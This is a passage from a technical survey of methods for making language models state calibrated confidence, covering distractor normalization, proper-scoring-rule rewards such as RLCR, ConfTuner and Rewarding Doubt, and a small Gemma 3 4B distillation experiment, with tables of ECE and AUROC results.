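| Method | Answers at the five most common values | ECE | AUROC | AUARC, stepwise | Cost |
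|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Stated confidence | 92% | 0.235 | 0.661 | 0.713 | 1.7 |
| Token-weighted confidence | 1% | 0.234 | 0.670 | 0.736 | 1.7 |
| Mean stated confidence over four answers | 45% | 0.238 | 0.678 | 0.734 | 6.8 |

Weighting removed almost all the ties without requiring extra compute. On the film reviews, the number of distinct values rose from 8 to 630. The ECE hardly changed, so the finer values were not better calibrated.

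The gain of 2.3 points in AUARC, the area under the accuracy-rejection curve, probably overstates the improvement. Suppose a model uses three values equally often, and its answers at those values are right 50, 70 and 90 percent of the time. The stepwise area is 0.80. Breaking the ties at random adds no information, but it raises the area to about 0.83 because a system can then reject only some of the answers that shared a value. Random tie-breaking leaves the AUROC, as usually calculated, unchanged on average, and the AUROC rose by only 0.9 points.

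On the film reviews, a system using the finer values could reach 98 percent accuracy by rejecting 28.1 percent of the answers, instead of 39.7 percent with the original values. But the original values gave 97.9 percent accuracy with 23.6 percent rejected, and rejecting answers at random from the next tied group would, on average, reach 98 percent with about 26 percent rejected. The finer values make it easier to set a cutoff, but this example, too, gives no sign that they rank the tied answers better than chance.

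Averaging repeated samples breaks ties in a similar way, since stated values of 95, 95, 90 and 95 have a mean of 93.75. If the answer stays the same across samples, this mean is a noisy estimate of the average that token weighting calculates directly. The two methods gave similar results, but sampling took four times as much compute. The probabilities of this model's confidence digits therefore contained little of the missing information.

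### Asking about other answers

Asking the model about answers it did not give provides more information. Wang and Stengel-Eskin (2025) explain in *Calibrating Verbalized Confidence with Self-Generated Distractors* that a model that has learned little about a subject may accept whatever claim the prompt contains. If it has not learned when the actor Kang Ji-hwan was born, it might give 60 percent to 1980 and also 60 percent to 1990.

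Their method, DINCO, has the model generate several alternative answers and rate each one separately. It then divides the confidence in the original answer by the total:

$$\text{normalized confidence} = \frac{p_0}{\max(1,\; p_0 + p_1 + \dots + p_K)}$$

Here p₀ is the confidence in the original answer and p₁ to p_K are the confidences in the alternatives. Suppose a model gives 90 percent to each of two answers. For the first, it gives the alternatives 80, 70 and 10 percent, so the total is 250 and the normalized confidence is 36 percent. For the second, it gives them 5, 5 and 0 percent, so the total is 100 and the confidence stays at 90 percent. The tie disappears because the model gives less confidence to the second answer's alternatives.

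The full method uses a small language model to give less weight to alternatives that repeat one another or do not contradict the original answer. It then averages the normalized confidence with the share of sampled answers that agree with the original.

The main tests measured confidence as the token probability of "yes" when the model judged whether an answer was correct, so the results do not cover written percentages. With Qwen3-8B on TriviaQA, normalization alone lowered the ECE from 0.240 to 0.171 and raised the AUROC from 0.817 to 0.853. The full method lowered the ECE to 0.097 and raised the AUROC to 0.879. The share of answer pairs with different confidence rose from 67 to 99.8 percent. The method used five samples and five alternatives, and needed 32 percent more computation than ten samples alone.

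Written percentages gave weaker results. The table shows Wang and Stengel-Eskin's results for two commercial models on SimpleQA.

| Method | GPT-4.1, ECE | GPT-4.1, AUROC | Gemini 2.5 Flash, ECE | Gemini 2.5 Flash, AUROC |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Several guesses with percentages in one reply | 0.338 | 0.632 | 0.535 | 0.566 |
| Normalized percentage | 0.213 | 0.607 | 0.208 | 0.595 |
| Normalized percentage and agreement combined | 0.161 | 0.605 | 0.079 | 0.697 |
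| Agreement among sampled answers alone | 0.220 | 0.750 | 0.170 | 0.748 |

Normalization lowered stated confidence towards the models' accuracy, but the normalized values separated right answers from wrong ones less well than simple agreement did. If the percentages for the alternatives also cluster at a few high values, dividing by their total can do little more than lower the average.

Rating the alternatives separately matters because a model that sees them together can use arithmetic to make its confidences add up to 100%. *Reaching Beyond the Mode* (2026) instead trains a model to list several answers in one reply, each with its own confidence. For questions with one right answer, the reward requires these confidences to sum to at most 100%.

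A model can also explore alternatives in its reasoning. Podolak and Verma (2025), in *Read Your Own Mind*, forced DeepSeek R1-32B to reason for longer by adding "Wait" whenever it was about to stop. On 270 questions, 100 to 500 tokens of reasoning raised the AUROC of its stated confidence from 0.56 to 0.80. Mean confidence fell to about 80 percent on wrong answers and stayed near 95 percent on right ones. On factual questions, about 220 tokens instead of 16 raised the AUROC from 0.66 to 0.84. Accuracy rose only from 51 to 53 percent, so that improvement did not depend on better answers. GPT-4o-mini, given only the longest reasoning texts, predicted errors about as well as DeepSeek's own numbers did. Podolak and Verma conclude that the model has no usable sense of its uncertainty until it has written out the alternatives. That goes too far, because the activations could also carry a signal,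 as other researchers have found in other models. The prompt also told the model to keep reassessing its confidence as it reasoned, which may have contributed to the effect.

### Training on the model's success rate

Lin and colleagues were the first to successfully train a model to state calibrated percentages, and they did so without rewards or sampling. They divided arithmetic questions into types, such as additions with a certain number of digits, and measured how often GPT-3 got each type right. They then trained it on about 10,000 of its own answers, each labelled with the success rate for its question type. An easy question of a difficult type could therefore get too low a label. For example, 10 × 10 might get a low confidence because most two-digit multiplications are hard for GPT-3.

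The labels included numbers such as 19, 44, 59 and 67 percent, and the model learned to write such values, which shows that training can change rounding. But the results suggested that the model wrote only numbers that had appeared in its training examples, so it had learned a larger set of values, not a continuous scale. In another version, the model used five words for its confidence. Arbitrary names such as "john" and "sam" worked very slightly better than words from "lowest" to "highest", so the labels did not have to have a familiar meaning.

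The skill carried over only partly to new kinds of arithmetic. The model had learned from addition and subtraction, where its median accuracy was 21 percent. On questions with several right answers, such as naming a prime number below 208, its median accuracy was 65 percent and its stated confidence was too low. Its Brier score on these questions was 0.220 in one of the paper's tables and 0.290 in another, both better than the 0.341 for a constant baseline. On multiplication and division, it scored 0.155 or 0.127, depending on the table, while the constant baseline scored 0.153 and token probabilities did best at 0.104.

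With 50 labelled examples in the prompt and no training, GPT-3's confidence was almost as well calibrated as after training, provided the researchers averaged its five most probable confidence tokens. Fifty examples can cover only a small part of the 21 kinds of task, so they probably helped the model express information it already had.

### Rewards that favour the true probability

Labels for whole groups of questions are crude, and a scoring rule makes them unnecessary. A scoring rule is proper if a model gets its best expected score by stating the true probability. For the Brier score, let c be the chance that an answer is right and p the stated confidence. The expected penalty and its slope are

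$$E(p) = c(1-p)^2 + (1-c)p^2$$

$$E'(p) = 2(p-c)$$

The slope is negative below c and positive above it, so the penalty is smallest at p = c. A trainer only needs to know whether each answer was right.

Damani, Puri and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Binary Rewards*, added this penalty to the usual reward of 1 for a right answer. They call the method RLCR, for reinforcement learning with calibration rewards. If the model states the true chance c, its expected reward is

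$$c - c(1-c) = c^2$$

This grows with c, so the model still does best by giving the answer most likely to be right. The Brier penalty alone would not ensure this, because a deliberately wrong answer given with 0 percent confidence receives no penalty.

A logarithmic penalty causes the same problem even with the added reward for right answers. An answer with a 50 percent chance of being right has an expected reward of 0.5 − 0.69 = −0.19, while a deliberately wrong answer at 0 percent gets 0. *Rewarding Doubt* (Bani-Harouni, Pellegrini and colleagues, 2025) avoided this problem by generating the answer first and training only the confidence, on a scale from 0 to 10. The reward is log p for a right answer and log(1 − p) for a wrong one, with limits that keep it finite.

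*ConfTuner* uses the Brier penalty without reinforcement learning. It takes the probability q_i of each whole number i from 0 to 100 and computes the average penalty over all of them, where y is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

$$\sum_{i=0}^{100} q_i \left(y - \frac{i}{100}\right)^2$$

This is smallest on average when the model puts all its probability on the whole number closest to the true chance, such as 67 for a chance of two thirds.

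The table compares results on the training task with averages over other tasks. The starting point is the model before confidence training, except for RLCR, where it is the same base model after ordinary reinforcement learning. The averages for the last four rows come from the individual results in the two papers.

| Method and model | ECE, trained task | ECE, new tasks | AUROC, trained task | AUROC, new tasks |
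|---|---|---|---|---|
| RLCR, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.37 → 0.03 | 0.46 → 0.21 | 0.50 → 0.69 | 0.50 → 0.68 |
| *Rewarding Doubt*, Llama 3 8B | 0.35 → 0.02 | 0.37 → 0.20 | 0.59 → 0.86 | 0.53 → 0.65 |
| *ConfTuner*, Llama 3.1 8B | 0.48 → 0.04 | 0.23 → 0.13 | 0.69 → 0.74 | 0.57 → 0.66 |
| *ConfTuner*, Qwen2.5 7B | 0.63 → 0.42 | 0.31 → 0.25 | 0.69 → 0.72 | 0.60 → 0.68 |
| *ConfTuner*, Ministral 8B | 0.68 → 0.10 | 0.38 → 0.21 | 0.52 → 0.79 | 0.52 → 0.65 |

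The gains carry over to new tasks but shrink. The ECE on the trained task fell below 0.05 in three of the five cases, while on new tasks it stayed between 0.13 and 0.25. All five AUROCs on new tasks ended between 0.65 and 0.68. The question sets differ, so this narrow range may be partly a coincidence.

RLCR may do well on its trained task partly because missing text gives the model an easy clue. The questions, from the HotpotQA dataset, came with paragraphs of text, and for two thirds of them the researchers had removed one or both of the paragraphs needed for the answer. A model can learn to lower its confidence when a paragraph is missing, but this doesn't help on questions that come without any text. When Damani and colleagues trained the model on math problems instead, its ECE on new tasks was 0.25, compared with 0.49 after ordinary reinforcement learning.

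RLCR also makes replies longer, because the model analyses its uncertainty before stating a number. On HotpotQA, replies averaged 249 tokens, compared with 92 after ordinary training. Without the analysis, they averaged 113 tokens and the ECE was 0.09 instead of 0.03, so most of the improvement came from the reward. Averaging the confidence from several analyses of the same answer improved the Brier score only modestly, since repeated analyses mostly gave similar numbers.

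Bani-Harouni and colleagues published the clearest change in the distribution of values. Before training, Llama 3 8B mostly stated a confidence of 8 or more out of 10. Afterwards its values spread over much more of the scale, including the low end, while its accuracy stayed at 63 percent. On the same questions, Leng and colleagues' two modified forms of preference tuning left the ECE at 0.33 and 0.36. The training by Bani-Harouni and colleagues transferred unevenly to other questions. The ECE fell from 0.45 to 0.11 on medical exam questions but rose from 0.28 to 0.29 on CommonsenseQA, although the AUROC on CommonsenseQA improved from 0.54 to 0.64. Each training run took seven days on one graphics processor.

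Training with *ConfTuner* took only four minutes on four processors and used 2,000 questions with one answer each. The training used percentages, but confidence stated as "high", "medium" or "low" also improved. With Llama, the average AUROC for these words rose from 0.57 to 0.65, so the training had changed more than the model's preference for certain digits.

The same researchers trained Llama to rate answers from GPT-4o. Its ratings had an average ECE of 0.097 and an AUROC of 0.63, compared with 0.164 and 0.59 for GPT-4o's own stated confidence. The smaller model had no access to GPT-4o's activations, so it must have relied on the questions and answers. These methods therefore teach, in part, a general skill of recognizing likely errors from the question or answer.

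### Runs in which low values never return

Later researchers often found that stated confidence values stayed clustered even when the reward was a proper scoring rule. When Wang and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B, the model wrote low values too rarely to learn from them, and it improved its average calibration only by changing how often it wrote each of a few common values.

*From Hidden States to Stated Confidence* (2026) describes a similar failure with Qwen3-14B. Over 437 training steps with 32 replies per question, mean stated confidence stayed between 0.91 and 0.93, while accuracy varied between 0.69 and 0.81. A number that the model has a 1 percent chance of stating will be missing from all 32 replies 72 percent of the time, so the training would often have had no low value to reward. The researchers had tuned these runs only lightly and do not claim that the method cannot work. Supervised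 training of the same starting model, based on its activations, lowered the ECE to 0.031 on the trained task.

Supervised training can restore rare values faster because it pushes the model towards them more strongly. In the earlier example, where a model wrote 0.3 in only 1 percent of cases, the reward pushed it towards 0.3 with a strength of about 0.004. A supervised example with 0.3 as the correct text pushes with a strength of one minus the current probability, or 0.99. The two kinds of training use different units, so the ratio is not exact, but the difference is very large.

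*ConfTuner*'s penalty lies between these cases. Its push on each number has the same formula as the average push in reinforcement learning, so the push on rare numbers is still weak. But rare numbers get that push at every step, because the method calculates the penalty for all 101 numbers, even those the model does not write. *Beyond Verbalized Confidence* (2026) also identifies sampling a number as the step that RLCR and related methods share, and proposes a confidence output that training can adjust directly.

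Rewards do even less to restore fine values. *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning* (2026) reports that a model trained with RLCR on math problems still mostly stated high values with one decimal, such as 0.9, and almost never stated very low ones. Three related methods gave similar results, with a few more answers near zero and an occasional 0.85 or 0.95. Rounding persists because the Brier score barely penalizes it, so even a fully trained model may still round. Writing 0.9 when the true chance is 0.88 adds only 0.0004 to the expected penalty, compared with 0.42 for writing 0.95 when the true chance is 0.3.

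In *Cross-Question Reliable Reinforcement Learning*, RLCR's calibration did not carry over to new tasks. RLCR had a lower ECE than the paper's own method on the task it was trained on, but not on other tasks. *Rewarding Doubt* shows that reinforcement learning can restore low confidence values. The papers differ in model, scale, reward and length of training, so it is unclear which of these explains their different results.

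### Cacioli's experiment with Gemma 3 4B

In *Distilling Self-Consistency into Verbal Confidence*, Cacioli (2026) tried to teach a small model to state, in a single reply, a confidence that reflected how often it was right over ten replies. He had Gemma 3 4B answer 2,000 TriviaQA questions ten times each and counted the right answers to each question. He converted these counts into confidence targets from 5 percent (none right) to 95 percent (all right). He then trained the model on its most common answer to each question, followed by the target.

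The preregistered plan kept only the questions on which the most common answer was right, to avoid training the model on false answers. This left 1,107 questions, most of them with a target of 95 percent. The model did worse after training. Its AUROC fell from 0.554 to 0.509, its accuracy fell from 57.2 to 49.6 percent, and its ceiling rate rose from 97.7 to 98.4 percent. Under the rules Cacioli had set in advance, the result was negative and the project should stop.

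The plan had removed almost all low-confidence examples, so always writing 95 was nearly the best way to fit the training data. Cacioli then repeated the training with all 2,000 questions. On 1,000 new questions, the AUROC rose to 0.774 and the ceiling rate fell to 49.8 percent. As a control, he trained another copy with the targets randomly reassigned among the questions, and its AUROC was 0.501. The improvement therefore depended on pairing each question with its own target.

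The trained model stated almost only two values. It gave 5 percent on 494 answers, of which 22.3 percent were right, and 95 percent on 498 answers, of which 77.1 percent were right. From these figures, its ECE was about 0.18, compared with at least 0.36 before training, as inferred from the ceiling rate and the accuracy. Training restored low values but not finer ones. The targets explain this, since the model had got all ten answers right or all ten wrong on 85 percent of the training questions.

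The second result is weaker evidence than the first. Cacioli chose the change after seeing why the plan had failed, and tested it on one model with one random starting point. Accuracy fell by 7.5 points, so the model was rating a different set of answers, and some of the improvement may come from answers that were easier to judge. The control makes it unlikely that this explains the whole improvement.

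The targets also depend on whether the model's answers are right. Cacioli counted correct answers, which requires an answer key, whereas self-consistency measures how often a model repeats an answer, right or wrong. The AUROC of 0.999 he reports for this count therefore doesn't show what a model could learn by comparing its own answers. In Wang and Stengel-Eskin's tests, agreement among samples from the same model had an AUROC of 0.713 on TriviaQA.

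On MMLU, which was not part of the training, the AUROC rose from 0.535 to 0.616, but accuracy also rose from 54.2 to 77.4 percent. Such a large gain from training on trivia is hard to explain. The trained model formatted its answers differently, so Cacioli had to parse them with different rules. The control gave a readable answer to only 66 of 498 questions, so it cannot show whether the confidence targets caused the gain.

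### Habit and missing knowledge

The successful attempts show that much of the clustering at high percentages comes from how models habitually express confidence. In *Rewarding Doubt*, training applied only to the number that followed a finished answer. Accuracy stayed the same, but the AUROC rose from 0.59 to 0.86. The questions, the answers and the model's existing computations must therefore have contained signs of likely errors that its original numbers did not reflect. GPT-3's improvement with 50 examples supports the same conclusion, as do the experiments that lowered stated confidence by changing a few internal components.

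However, some of the improvement may come from information the model did not already have. Training on thousands of marked answers also teaches a model which kinds of question it tends to get wrong, such as those about minor sporting events. This knowledge helps most on similar questions, so results on new tasks are a better guide to how much of the improvement came from information the model already had. In *Rewarding Doubt*, the AUROC rose by 0.27 on the trained task and by about 0.13 on the others. This comparison is rough, because errors may be harder to predict on the new tasks.

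The failures have more than one cause. In Cacioli's preregistered run, nothing in the examples favored low values, and in several reinforcement learning runs the model rarely produced them. Neither result shows that the model lacked information about its errors. Better evidence of that comes from models that learned to state lower values but still gave many wrong answers higher confidence than right ones on unfamiliar tasks. Damani and colleagues found that even after RLCR, a model's confidence in mutually exclusive answers often added up to more than 100 percent on such tasks.
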